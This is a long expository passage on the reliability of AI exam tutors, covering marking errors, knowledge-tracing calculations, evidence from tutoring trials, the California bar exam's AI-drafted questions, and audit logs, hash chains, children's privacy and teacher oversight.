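Students are also more likely to catch a marking error when the tutor rejects a correct answer than when it accepts a wrong one, because a rejection gives them a reason to check and they may redo the calculation or ask a friend. The classmate who overlooked a flower bed and got credit for 4000 has no reason to check and will move on, and the tutor's later advice will be based on the wrong mark.

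Complaints are therefore a biased count of errors. Suppose students noticed half of the faulty feedback on correct answers in the Munich exam but only a tenth of the faulty feedback on incorrect ones. They would report about 29 of the 167 errors, and the developer would conclude that the system was wrong about 1 percent of the time. Roughly half of the reports would concern correct answers, although these received less than a fifth of the faulty feedback. These detection rates are invented, but any similar difference between them would distort the count in the same direction.

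Asking the tutor to double-check is less useful than it seems, because a student who types "is it 4000?" is using the kind of phrasing that made the models in Arvin's experiment more likely to give the student's answer. Asking the question again in a new conversation, without mentioning any answer, is better, though the same model may repeat its misreading.

Students can check some answers without the tutor by putting a solution back into the original equation, estimating whether an area is plausible, or working on past papers with official keys. These checks work best for final answers. They help little with a wrong explanation of a concept, which a student revising alone may not discover until a teacher or a textbook contradicts it.

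## Turning answers into study advice

An AI exam tutor turns a student's answers into study advice in five steps. It records each answer, decides which skills the question tested, updates its estimate of whether the student has those skills, chooses the next exercise, and revises the longer-term study plan. If the tutor marks an answer incorrectly, the error carries through these steps and affects the plan.

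### From a mark to a mastery estimate

Nguyen and colleagues list the details of wrong answers, but not right ones, among the inputs to V-MATH's study adviser. If the tutor wrongly accepts 4000 for the playground question, the adviser may therefore receive only the mark gained, with no sign that the student missed a flower bed.

The adviser then matches each mistake to a skill on a fixed list based on the specification matrix. The playground question needs several skills, including integrating the curve and subtracting the right number of beds from the rectangle. If the question is listed under "areas by integration", a student who integrates correctly but miscounts the beds will get more practice at integration. Application-level questions are the hardest to match to one skill because they have several steps.

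The next step is to update the mastery estimate, which is the estimated probability that the student has learned a given skill. A standard method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the mid-1990s. It assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it. As *StudentSim* (2026) summarises the method, it uses four numbers:

- the **prior** $p$, the probability that the student has the skill before answering
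- the **slip rate** $s$, the probability that a student who has the skill still answers wrongly
- the **guess rate** $g$, the probability that a student who lacks the skill answers correctly
- the **learning rate** $t$, the probability that a student who lacks the skill picks it up from one exercise

After a mark, the tutor first works out how likely it is that the student had the skill:

$$p_{\text{right}} = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)g} \qquad p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)(1-g)}$$

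It then allows for learning from the exercise itself:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{mark}} + (1 - p_{\text{mark}})\,t$$

Here $p_{\text{mark}}$ is whichever of the first two results applies, and $p_{\text{new}}$ becomes the prior for the next question.

Suppose the prior probability that a student knows a skill is 0.5, the slip rate is 0.1, the guess rate is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1. A correct answer raises the probability to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, and the allowance for learning raises it to 0.84. If an error in the answer key causes the same answer to be marked wrong, the probability falls to 0.05/0.45, or 0.11, and the allowance for learning raises it to 0.20.

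The table follows a student who answers every question correctly.

| Questions answered | Estimate if every key is right | Estimate if the first key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 4 | Above 0.99 | 0.97 |

If the tutor treats a skill as mastered at 0.95, the faulty key raises the practice needed from two questions to four. That is a small burden, but it assumes that the later keys are right and that the tutor keeps setting similar questions. With the estimate at 0.20, the tutor may instead send the student back to the basics. If the next questions come from the same faulty template, the estimate stays low however well the student does, and is 0.12 after three answers in a row are marked wrong.

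False acceptances are harder to recover from. Two of them raise the tutor's estimate for a classmate who lacks the skill from 0.50 to 0.96. The tutor then moves on to something else and collects no more answers that could correct the estimate.

A marking error also matters most at the start. An error that lowers an estimate from 0.50 to 0.20 would lower an estimate of 0.96 only to 0.79. A cautious developer could therefore begin each skill with past-paper questions, which have official answer keys, and leave generated questions for later.

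Raising the slip rate to allow for faulty keys helps little. If one key in 20 is wrong, the slip rate in the example rises from 0.1 to about 0.145, and an answer marked wrong still lowers the estimate to 0.24. The guess rate should at least depend on the question format. For true/false questions, a student who knows nothing has a guess rate of 0.5, so a right answer only raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.68.

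To choose the next exercise, a simple tutor picks the skill with the lowest estimate and makes the questions harder as the estimate rises. The longer plan must also account for the time left and how many marks each topic carries. The basic method ignores forgetting, so a skill rated 0.96 in January still has that rating in June. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of research on AI tutoring, notes that later versions model forgetting and question difficulty. V-MATH's adviser can also set full mock exams, which give fresh evidence on skills the student has not practised for months.

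### Whether a language model can estimate mastery

A teacher can check these calculations on paper. The tests so far suggest that a tutor built on an LLM shouldn't replace them with the model's estimate of how well the student knows each skill.

*Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well an LLM and deep knowledge tracing, which uses a small neural network trained on students' past answers, predicted whether a student would get the next question right. The data came from about 8,000 students on ASSISTments. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, a small open LLM, both as released and after further training on the same data.

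| Method | Prediction score (AUC) | Updates in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.83 | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B, further trained | 0.77 | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B, as released | 0.69 | 50% |

AUC is the probability that a system rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An update is in the wrong direction if it lowers the estimate after a right answer or raises it after a wrong one. Llama as released updated in the wrong direction half the time, as often as if it had ignored the student's answer.

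In one case, a student correctly answered three questions in a row on multiplying and dividing integers. The further-trained model raised its estimate after the first answer, lowered it to 50 percent after the second, and raised it to 85 percent after the third, still below its level after the first. A study plan that followed these estimates would drop the topic, bring it back and drop it again, even though the student made no mistakes.

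Deep knowledge tracing did best, but its 41 percent rate of wrong-direction updates is still high. Some of these updates may be reasonable reactions to what the student did on other skills in between. Bayesian knowledge tracing is much more predictable. With the settings in the example, it never lowers an estimate after a right answer, and it raises one after a wrong answer only if the estimate is below about 0.11.

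Hooshyar and colleagues gave the LLM question numbers and skill names but not the questions themselves, which made the test harder. They also kept only questions that tested a single skill, so in that respect the test was easier than an exam tutor's job. They tested just one small model, and current models are far more capable.

Other recent tests support the same conclusion, though they measured prediction, not consistency. In *FoundationalASSIST*, four larger open models predicted students' answers with 52 to 56 percent accuracy, compared with 51.3 percent for always guessing "correct". Bhattacharyya, Mitton and Abboud (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, found that specialised knowledge-tracing models predicted answers better than several LLMs and were much faster and cheaper to run. Two of the three researchers work for the learning platform Eedi.

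LLMs are more useful for reading evidence that a conventional program cannot, such as a student's explanation in a chat, which may show a misunderstanding that a single number does not. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes systems in which an LLM identifies the skills in a conversation and judges whether the student used them correctly. A conventional method can then turn those judgements into an estimate.

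### How V-MATH chooses its advice

V-MATH's student profile includes proficiency in each topic, but Nguyen and colleagues give no formula for calculating it. They do give one for choosing advice, which the LLM adapts from similar students' cases in the case memory:

$$\pi(a \mid s, m) = \sum_{c} \mu(c \mid s, m)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c).$$

Here $s$ is the student's profile, $m$ is the case memory, $c$ is one past case and $a$ is a possible recommendation. The weight $\mu$ is the probability of retrieving case $c$, and the weights of all the cases add up to 1. The last term is the probability that the LLM recommends $a$ given $s$ and $c$. The sum, $\pi$, is the overall probability of recommending $a$.

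Suppose the system finds three similar cases, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The LLM would recommend more integration exercises with a probability of 0.9 after seeing the first case, 0.2 after the second and 0.1 after the third. The overall probability is 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.01, or 0.61. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the first case, so if that case is bad, the advice probably will be too.

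V-MATH can retrieve either the most similar cases or those with the highest predicted value, which the system learns from past results. The second method is more vulnerable to a faulty key. If one case has a value of 0.9 only because the keys repeated the flower-bed mistake and the student learned to match them, this method would choose it over a sound case with a value of 0.5.

In V-MATH's weighting formula, a case's weight grows exponentially with its value. How strongly the system favours high values depends on a separate setting, which the paper does not report. With a setting of 0.2, the faulty case would get 88 percent of the weight and the sound one 12 percent. If the faulty case had been given the value it deserved, 0.1, the shares would be reversed.

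V-MATH also saves each new episode, so reusing a bad case produces more like it, and deleting the original would leave these in place. The memory sensibly keeps failures as well as successes, but if a wrong answer key makes good advice look like a failure, the system may steer later students away from that advice.

Even with perfect answer keys, V-MATH's measure of success could be misleading. It can combine higher scores, shorter solving times and student or teacher satisfaction. Easier exercises would tend to improve all three, so a plan that avoids a student's hardest topic could look successful until the exam.

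A teacher who doubts a recommendation needs to see what it was based on. With knowledge tracing, the teacher needs the student's answers, the answer keys, the four numbers and the rule for choosing the next exercise. With V-MATH, the teacher would also need the retrieved cases, their weights, and the LLM's prompt and output. As described, V-MATH's stored cases do not include the questions or answer keys, so a teacher could see that marks rose but could not tell whether the marking was wrong.

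The teacher could test the advice by correcting the disputed mark or removing the case with the most weight, then running the recommendation again to see whether it changes. Because an LLM's output varies, each test would need several runs. If the advice depends on a single old case, the teacher should look at that case before the student follows the advice.

### Whether the advice helps students learn

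Nguyen and colleagues report that students' scores rose by 11.8 points after they followed V-MATH's advice, and that repeated errors fell by 43 percent. They do not describe a control group or the tests, or say how many students took part or how long the study lasted. They tested the case memory only on solving exam questions, so there is no evidence that it improves the study advice.

Some of the fall in repeated errors would probably have happened anyway. In the knowledge-tracing example, a student who has just got a question wrong has a 28 percent chance of getting the next one right without learning anything, because the first answer may have been a slip and the second may be a lucky guess. A tutor that picks out recent mistakes and later counts how many recur will therefore record an improvement even if its advice is useless.

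A better-controlled study shows how much scores can rise without a tutor. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people practice tests for the GRE, an American graduate school admission exam. Participants took a mathematics or verbal test, reviewed their mistakes for about five minutes, and then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. They then took a second test with new questions. Those who watched the videos still gained 7.8 percentage points. If V-MATH's points are on the same scale, a similar effect could account for about two-thirds of its gain, although the exams and students were different.

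The AI tutors raised scores by about 6 points more than the videos did. On average, their students gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, a difference small enough to meet the study's test of statistical equivalence. The equivalence finding is less secure than you would expect from the number of participants, because only 140 sessions had human tutors. It held for mathematics but not for the verbal test on its own, and one alternative analysis did not confirm it for either.

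Handshake AI, which ran the study, recruited university students with a median age of 21. These students may be better at directing an hour of their own learning than school students revising alone. They took the second test straight after the session, so the study does not show how much they remembered weeks later.

Each AI tutor in the study planned its own lesson. It received every question from the first test, along with the student's answer, the correct answer and the time taken. It chose which concepts to teach, in what order and for how long, without a separate estimate of the student's mastery. For each concept, the plan gave a reason and listed the missed questions that supported it. Exam tutors could easily do the same, which would let a teacher check the advice against the student's mistakes.

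Fifty-one experienced GRE tutors compared pairs of these plans without knowing which model had written them. They judged whether each plan chose relevant concepts, put the important ones first and divided the time well. Plans from Anthropic's Opus models did particularly well, but those models' students did not clearly learn more. The gains with 12 AI tutors ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, with no statistically significant differences among them. Expert approval alone is therefore weak evidence that a plan works, although a good plan may matter more over several months than in a single hour.

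More detailed instructions for diagnosing mistakes made no clear difference either. In an early pilot, students gained less when the tutors had to work through misconceptions question by question and follow other detailed guidance. With two later models, students gained more when the tutors had the detailed instructions. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The tutors also wrote practice questions and answer keys, and students could click a button to disagree with an answer. Students disputed 523 of 21,769 mathematics answers (2.4 percent) and 120 of 23,694 verbal ones (0.5 percent). Students using GPT-5.4 mini disputed about 11 percent of its mathematics answers, yet they gained 13.0 points overall, slightly more than the 12.6 points gained by students using Opus 5. Nobody checked whether the disputed answers were wrong. Northcutt and colleagues had no group that practised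 GRE questions without a tutor, so they cannot say how much the tutoring added to the practice.

### A trial of choosing the next exercise

A trial in Taipei gives more direct evidence on choosing exercises. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month Python course in ten high schools. All the students had the same lessons and the same AI tutor. Half, chosen at random, did exercises in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each exercise for the other half.

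The algorithm used reinforcement learning, which looks for the choices that earn the highest total reward. It was rewarded for matching the difficulty of an exercise to the student's current level. Ordinary knowledge tracing did not suit the course because students resubmitted their code until it worked. Their last answer was always right, while their first was usually wrong because of small typing or syntax errors. Estimates based only on first attempts would have shown that no student mastered anything.

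Chung and colleagues instead had an LLM count each student's serious attempts, ignoring typos and changes in formatting. A conventional program used the counts to estimate how quickly the student was learning. If $E$ is the number of attempts the student currently needs on an easy exercise and $c$ is the lowest number they are likely to reach, the program assumes that one more exercise changes $E$ to

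$$E_{\text{new}} = c + (E - c)\,e^{-\tau(1.2 + d)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the student's learning speed, and the difficulty $d$ runs from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. For a student with $E = 5$, $c = 2$ and $\tau = 0.2$, an easy exercise lowers $E$ to 4.4 and a very hard one lowers it to 3.3. The program simulates the possible results of each difficulty level and picks the most promising level. The formula is built on the assumption that harder exercises teach more, and the researchers chose by hand when a student should move up a level.

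Students with personalised exercises scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the other group on the final exam, which they took on paper without AI. Both groups completed about the same number of exercises. The gain seems to have come from spending more time and making more attempts, though the trial was not designed to prove this. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The main result covers 770 of the 1,047 enrolled students, because the researchers excluded dropouts, students flagged for cheating and some others. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

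The algorithm chose only the difficulty of the next exercise. Every student covered the same topics in the same order, so the trial did not test advice about which topic to revise, and such advice is most of what an exam tutor's study adviser gives. Results from a Python course may also not carry over to mathematics, where students cannot run an answer to check it.

The trial's exercises were also much better than those an AI tutor writes during a session. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, drafted each exercise from the lecture slides and past problems, along with a solution and tests for marking students' code. A program ran the solution against the tests. If any failed, the program sent the error messages to Claude, which revised the exercise until every test passed. Teaching assistants then checked and edited every exercise before it went into the bank. Students could still report problems,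 and the researchers replied within 12 hours.

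## What an audit log must record

When a student reports a faulty question, a teacher needs to know what the student saw, why the system showed it, who approved it, who else saw it, and whether anyone has corrected it. A good audit log lets the teacher find this out even months later, when the people involved may have forgotten the details or left.

### From questions to fields

Each question calls for particular records. The last column compares them with what Nguyen and colleagues describe for V-MATH.

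| Question | What the log needs | V-MATH's published design |
|---|---|---|
| What did this student see? | Item and key version, the exact text and images shown, the time | Item, key and solution, but no version or date |
| Why did the system show it? | Source material, prompt, model version and settings, tool results, mastery estimate before and after | Planner's jobs, tool use, and student profiles before and after advice; no prompts or model version |
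| Who approved it? | Reviewer, version reviewed, edits, time | Not mentioned |
| Who else saw it? | Every display of that version, with each student's answer and mark | Performance histories, but item codes that are not unique |
| Was it corrected? | The correction, new marks, revised advice, notices sent | Not mentioned |

V-MATH's memories cover the student's side fairly well. The biggest gap is in the item record, which has no field for a version, a date, a model or a reviewer. If a developer corrected an answer key, the record would not show that the key had changed.

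The repeated codes may be a slip, because the format Nguyen and colleagues describe ends with a separate ID, which the samples leave out. V-MATH also names image files after these codes, so a second item coded 12_III_3 could overwrite the diagram in the playground solution.

A tutor's memory has a different purpose from an audit log. The tutor needs only the student's current profile to choose the next exercise, so it can discard the old one, but an investigator needs both. Log entries should therefore never be changed or deleted, and each correction should be added as a new entry that points to the old one.

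*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which prompt template and settings it used, and who approved them. The date alone may not identify the version, because companies often release a new version to some users before others. The details may also be spread across configuration files, test records and emails.

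Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and exceptions recorded in the same trail as the technical records. They also treat prompts as versioned, like software. Prompt versions matter for a tutor because deleting one line about rounding from the generator's prompt may change every later short-answer question, even though the model stays the same.

The fields a log needs vary from tutor to tutor. *Record-Keeping*, a guide to the EU's AI Act, suggests starting from each risk and asking which events would reveal it. For example, if the tool that converts a student's screenshot to text might drop a minus sign, the log needs both the screenshot and the converted text. An investigator who had only the converted text would see a correct solution and no sign of a fault.

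### A bar exam with missing records

In February 2025, about 4,200 people took California's bar exam. A contractor, ACS Ventures, had used ChatGPT to draft 29 of the 200 multiple-choice questions. Fortune reported that test takers learned of this only afterwards and that 23 of those questions counted towards their scores. The justices of the state's Supreme Court, which has the final say on admitting lawyers, had not known either, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025).

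The State Bar of California, which runs the state's bar exam, could not fully reconstruct what had happened. The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) reports that a programme director emailed ACS Ventures to ask for the questions, but that nobody now at the State Bar could identify who made the decision. Staff had not told the executive director or the governing board.

In its 2025 *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, the State Bar of California told the court that a subject-matter expert had reviewed every question before the exam. This was true only because he read all 200 questions twelve days before the exam. The auditors found that 23 questions had gone onto the exam without his earlier review. In the final reading, he found 60 questions that needed minor corrections and six that might be legally wrong. The State Bar made none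 of the changes because it had already printed and uploaded the questions, but it later left those six out of the scoring.

To be useful, an approval record must show which version the reviewer read, what the reviewer wanted to change, and whether anyone made those changes before release. An entry with only the word "reviewed" would have been accurate for all 200 questions, but it would have left out these details.

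The State Bar recorded the source of each question, which made it possible to compare the sources after the exam. The counts below come from the California State Auditor's *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026).

| Source | Questions | With performance issues | Removed from scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Ventures, using AI | 29 | 13 (45%) | 21% |
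| Kaplan, an exam preparation company | 117 | 19 (16%) | 15% |
| State Bar's first-year law exam | 54 | 8 (15%) | 11% |

Performance issues included questions that were too easy or too hard, and questions that weaker candidates answered as well as stronger ones. Weaker candidates did better than stronger ones (negative discrimination) on six of the 29 AI questions, compared with nine of Kaplan's 117.

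AI may not be the whole explanation. The State Bar ordered 18 of the 29 questions late to fill gaps in particular topics, and the other 11 had already appeared in a trial exam in November 2024. Nearly half of the 29 were on criminal law and procedure. ACS Ventures edited the questions' structure but did not check their legal accuracy before sending them for review. The exam's worst problems were software crashes and poor administration, which were unrelated to AI and affected far more of the exam.

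Even the comparison by source relies on a tracking spreadsheet whose data the California State Auditor classed as "of undetermined reliability". V-MATH's item record has no field for the source, so a developer could not use it to compare generated questions with those from past papers. Recording the source need not bias reviewers, because the system can hide the source from them, as the State Bar did with its review panels.

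### Why the output itself must be kept

Running the same prompt again with the same model version and settings often produces a different output, so a developer who stores only these to save space may be unable to reproduce the original output when someone complains.

An LLM builds its answer one token at a time, usually by choosing at random among likely continuations. Suppose it has a 98 percent chance of choosing the same token again at each step. The chance of getting an identical 200-token explanation is then

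$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.02,$$

or about one in fifty. The new explanation may well be correct, which would wrongly suggest that the student had misread the old one.

Developers can turn off the random choice of tokens, but the output may still vary. A provider's computers may do the same arithmetic in a different order, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Providers also update models and eventually retire them. A developer who runs an open model can keep a copy, but one who rents access to a model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on the provider to keep that version available.

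V-MATH's case memory grows after each episode, so the same request from the same student could retrieve different cases a month later. Even an unchanged model would then receive different input.

The log should therefore keep the output as the student saw it. For the playground question, that means the page with the stray instruction to choose option B, which is missing from V-MATH's data record. The recipe is still worth storing, because a developer needs it to look for the cause and test a repair on the same input.

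Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. If 1,000 students each had 50 exchanges a day for 200 days, and each exchange used 20 kilobytes, the log would reach 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Screenshots take more space, but the system needs to store each item version only once and can then refer to it.

### Detecting changes to the log

A developer who finds an embarrassing error may be tempted to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function, written $H$, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Each new fingerprint covers both the new record and the fingerprint before it:

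$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, \text{record}_i).$$

The symbol $\Vert$ means that the system joins the two pieces of text before it calculates the fingerprint.

A toy version with small numbers shows the effect. The fingerprint starts at 0. For each record, the software multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the number in the record, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The first log below holds the faulty answer key, a student's answer and a mark of zero. In the second, someone has changed the key to hide the mistake.

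| Record | Fingerprint in the original log | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Key: 4000, edited to 3200 | 23 | 96 |
| Student's answer: 3200 | 35 | 86 |
| Mark: 0 | 59 | 84 |

If the developer edits only the key, its stored fingerprint of 23 no longer matches. Recalculating the whole chain makes the log consistent again, but it changes every later fingerprint, including those of records that nobody touched, so the log ends in 84 instead of 59. A school that noted the 59 earlier can see that the log has changed.

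The toy function has only 97 possible fingerprints, so some edits would go undetected by chance. A real function such as SHA-256 has $2^{256}$, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

The chain protects against tampering by its owner only if someone else holds a recent fingerprint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring an AI agent's audit trail on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. For an exam tutor, sending each school the day's last fingerprint would probably be enough.

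A hash chain can show that someone altered a record, but not that the record was true. If the system logs 4000 as the answer key, the chain preserves it whether or not that answer is correct. It would also have preserved the State Bar's approval of questions that might be legally wrong. A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that the system never logged. If the student received a receipt with each question, such as a short code on the screen, a code with no matching record would reveal the gap.

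### A recall, step by step

Suppose a tutor released the playground question two weeks ago with 4000 as its answer key, and a student now disputes a mark. The student numbers in this example are invented.

A teacher solves the question, gets 3200 and withdraws the item. The developer then searches the log for that version of the item and finds that 240 students had received it.

| What the student entered | Students | Old mark | New mark |
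|---|---|---|---|
| 3200 | 100 | Wrong | Right |
| 4000 | 50 | Right | Wrong |
| Another number | 30 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Nothing | 60 | None | None |

The system re-marks the answers and changes 150 marks. The 30 students who entered another number keep their marks, but they also saw the faulty solution after answering. Another 12 students opened the solution without entering an answer. In all, 192 students saw the faulty solution. The other 48 saw only the question, which was sound, so they don't need a correction.

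Codes like V-MATH's would make the search much less precise. If three items shared a code and a different group of 240 students had seen each one, the search would list 720 students, 480 of whom had never seen the faulty item.

The system then recalculates the advice by replaying each student's later answers from the corrected mark. With the knowledge-tracing settings used earlier, the mastery estimate for a student who entered 3200 and got the next question right rises from 0.58 to 0.96, so the tutor can stop setting extra practice. For a classmate who entered 4000 and also got the next question right, the estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.58, and the topic goes back into the study plan. The replay cannot show how each student would have answered the exercises the tutor would have set if the original mark had been right.

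Next, the developer looks for anything that drew on the faulty item. The field for source material shows that the generator used it as an example for four new items. One of these has the same fault, and 26 students who were not on the first list have seen its solution, which brings the number to notify to 218. The developer also withdraws the affected episodes from the case memory so they cannot affect the advice other students get.

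Each student gets a short message with the correct solution and, where it applies, the new mark and study plan. Students who entered 4000 especially need to know that they missed a flower bed, because the tutor had told them they were right. Teachers get a list for their own classes. Two teachers had printed the question on a worksheet, and the log cannot show who received a copy, so they have to tell the whole class.

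The system logs each correction and message as a new entry. After a week, 200 of the 218 students have opened the message, and their teachers speak to the other 18.

### Standards for learning records

Schools often use several learning programs, and two standards let these programs share records. One of them, the Experience API (xAPI), dates from 2013 and describes each event as a statement with an actor, a verb and an object, such as "student 4821 answered item 17". A statement can also include the student's response, the score, the time and a revision number for the activity. Programs do not edit old statements. To withdraw one, a program adds a new statement that voids it, which suits a log where entries are only ever added.

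Caliper, published by the education technology consortium 1EdTech, defines sets of events for particular activities, including taking and grading a test, so that different programs describe the same activity in the same terms.

Either standard could record most of the student's side of the recall example, but both are older than today's AI tutors, and their basic fields do not cover prompts, model versions or retrieved cases. A developer can add these as extensions, but another company's software may not be able to read them. A practical solution is to keep a separate log of how the system generated each output and to identify each output by the same code in both logs.

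### Whether outsiders can check the tutor

A log helps an outsider only if it contains evidence about the developer's claims. *Audits for Trust* (Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) sets out a framework for judging this in educational AI. An auditor first lists the claims about a system, then identifies the evidence for each one and checks whether they can obtain and test it.

Researchers tried an audit framework on Moodle, a widely used learning platform with a feature that predicts which students will drop out of an online course. They identified seven claims to check, including that the predictions were accurate, that the feature reduced dropout, and that it worked equally well for students in different places and financial situations. They could effectively audit only three of the seven, even though Moodle publishes its code and keeps extensive logs.

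Moodle's evaluation mode reported summary scores but did not keep the individual predictions. V-MATH's accuracy tables have the same weakness. Moodle also lacked public test data, and its developers documented too little about why they designed the feature as they did.

An auditable claim can still be false. Moodle's developers say that users should always know when AI is in use. Fernsel and colleagues had enough evidence to reject this claim for the dropout feature, because it marked its predictions as uncertain but did not explicitly label them as AI-generated.

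An obvious first claim to check in an exam tutor is that its answer keys are correct. The evidence would be each key alongside the answer from a solver that had not seen the key, and an auditor would need permission to sample both at random. Fernsel and colleagues suggest giving auditors their own type of account. *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for educational AI, would require that independent inspectors can examine a system without relying only on screens and figures that the vendor controls.

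### Children's privacy

A log detailed enough for a recall also records a child's mistakes in detail. It shows when a student works and which topics they keep getting wrong. The chat may also include private details, since a student struggling late at night might mention an illness or trouble at home.

The developer can reduce the privacy risk by keeping names and contact details in one database and learning records in another, under a random code for each student. Someone investigating a faulty answer key then works only with codes, and a different person looks up the names to send messages. The records are still not anonymous, because a teacher could probably recognise a student from the times and scores of a class test.

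Raw chat is the most sensitive part of the log and usually the least useful in a recall. A developer could delete it after a few weeks, unless someone has disputed it or the law requires longer, and keep the item version, answer, mark and solution shown. Deletion is most harmful to the audit trail in Socratic tutoring, where the conversation is the explanation, because nobody can later check which hint led a student to leave a flower bed out of a calculation. Teachers should therefore review a sample of conversations before the deletion date.

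The developer can later delete the link between a student's code and name. The remaining records still show how often the tutor made mistakes, but the developer can no longer tell that student about an error. It makes sense to keep the link until the student has taken the exam and any appeal period has ended, unless the family asks for deletion sooner.

Removing a record from a hash chain leaves a gap that nobody can check, so the usual way to allow deletion is to store the personal record outside the chain and put only its fingerprint inside. A plain fingerprint can still reveal a short answer. Vietnam's answer sheet has four boxes, which allow fewer than 30,000 different entries, so a computer could try them all instantly and find the one that matches. The system should add a long random number to each record before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the record.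 The chain then stays intact, and the remaining fingerprint no longer reveals the answer.

Outside auditors may not need real students' records. Fernsel and colleagues suggest artificial data where privacy rules out real records, but they could not artificially create the interrelated records that Moodle's dropout feature needed. An auditor can test an answer key with an invented student much more easily, because the key does not depend on any student's history.

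Unequal feedback is harder to audit without personal data. Leaving a student's first language or family income out of the prompt protects privacy and removes one cause of unequal treatment. But if the developer holds no such information anywhere, nobody can check whether some groups still get worse feedback. A developer could ask a sample of families for permission to collect this information, then store it where auditors can use it but the tutor cannot.

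## Teacher oversight before, during and after use

Teacher oversight means that a teacher or tutor reviews what an AI exam tutor produces and has the power to correct it. This can happen before release, during a session or afterwards.

| | Before release | During a session | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the teacher sees | The question, key and solution, with the intended topic and level | Each draft message and the conversation so far | Past answers, marks, messages, advice and complaints |
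| What the teacher can change | The question, or whether it goes out at all | The message, before the student reads it | The question, the mark and later advice |
| Cost in time | Once per question | Once per message | As much as the school chooses |
| What slips through | Faults the reviewer overlooks, and anything the tutor writes later | Errors a busy tutor approves | Errors nobody samples, and harm already done |

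### Approving questions before release

VeriMath's reviewers saw each question with its answer key, solution, topic and requested level, and could compare it with a past exam question. They rejected about 43 percent of drafts. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the review screen should help teachers check a question's assumptions and whether its answer is unique. They add that it should show formulas as students will see them, since teachers still found formatting errors after an automatic repair step.

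*From Source-Based Quizzes to Reteaching Decisions* (2026) describes ClassQuest, a prototype that drafts quiz questions from teaching documents and publishes none without a teacher's approval. The teacher should check the learning objective, answer key, wrong options and source passage together, because the answer key can be wrong even when the quotation is genuine.

Teachers also improve questions that contain no errors. In *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026), they identified no mathematical errors in the final versions of AI-written problems. But they asked 25 times for clearer mathematics or different terms, and 16 times for different numbers. One problem about circles no longer included any circles. Students still made 18 comments about unclear mathematics, and one could not work out whether something was positive or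 negative. Teachers know what a question is supposed to ask, so they can easily overlook a gap that confuses a student. Trying new questions on a few students first would catch some of these gaps.

### Supervising messages: the LearnLM trial

The most detailed evidence on live supervision comes from a trial in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports the trial, which tested Google's teaching model, LearnLM, on Eedi's mathematics platform with 165 students aged 13 to 15.

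Students worked through short units of multiple-choice questions and received help when they got the first question in a unit wrong. The platform had randomly assigned 91 students to written hints matched to their wrong answer and 74 to tutoring by chat. Each tutoring session was then randomly assigned to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, worked in both kinds of session. In supervised sessions, they approved, edited or rewrote every draft before the student saw it. The student's screen looked the same in both kinds of session.

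Eedi links each wrong option to a known misconception, and LearnLM's prompt included the question, the student's answer, the correct solution and an explanation of the likely misconception. A tutor that has just written its own question doesn't have information this reliable.

The table gives success rates adjusted for students' earlier performance.

| Outcome | Written hints | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM | Guessing |
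|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Any later answer in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| First question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

The trial used the measure in the second row to judge whether a student had resolved the misconception. This measure overstates how well written hints worked, because a student had up to three further attempts and could succeed two times in three by guessing. Results on the second try show the benefit of a conversation more clearly.

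Students did 5.5 percentage points better on the next unit after tutoring by supervised LearnLM than after tutoring by a human alone. The 95 percent credible interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so there may be no real difference. The 971 tutoring sessions in the main analysis came from at most 74 students, and the next-unit result covers only students who reached that unit the same day.

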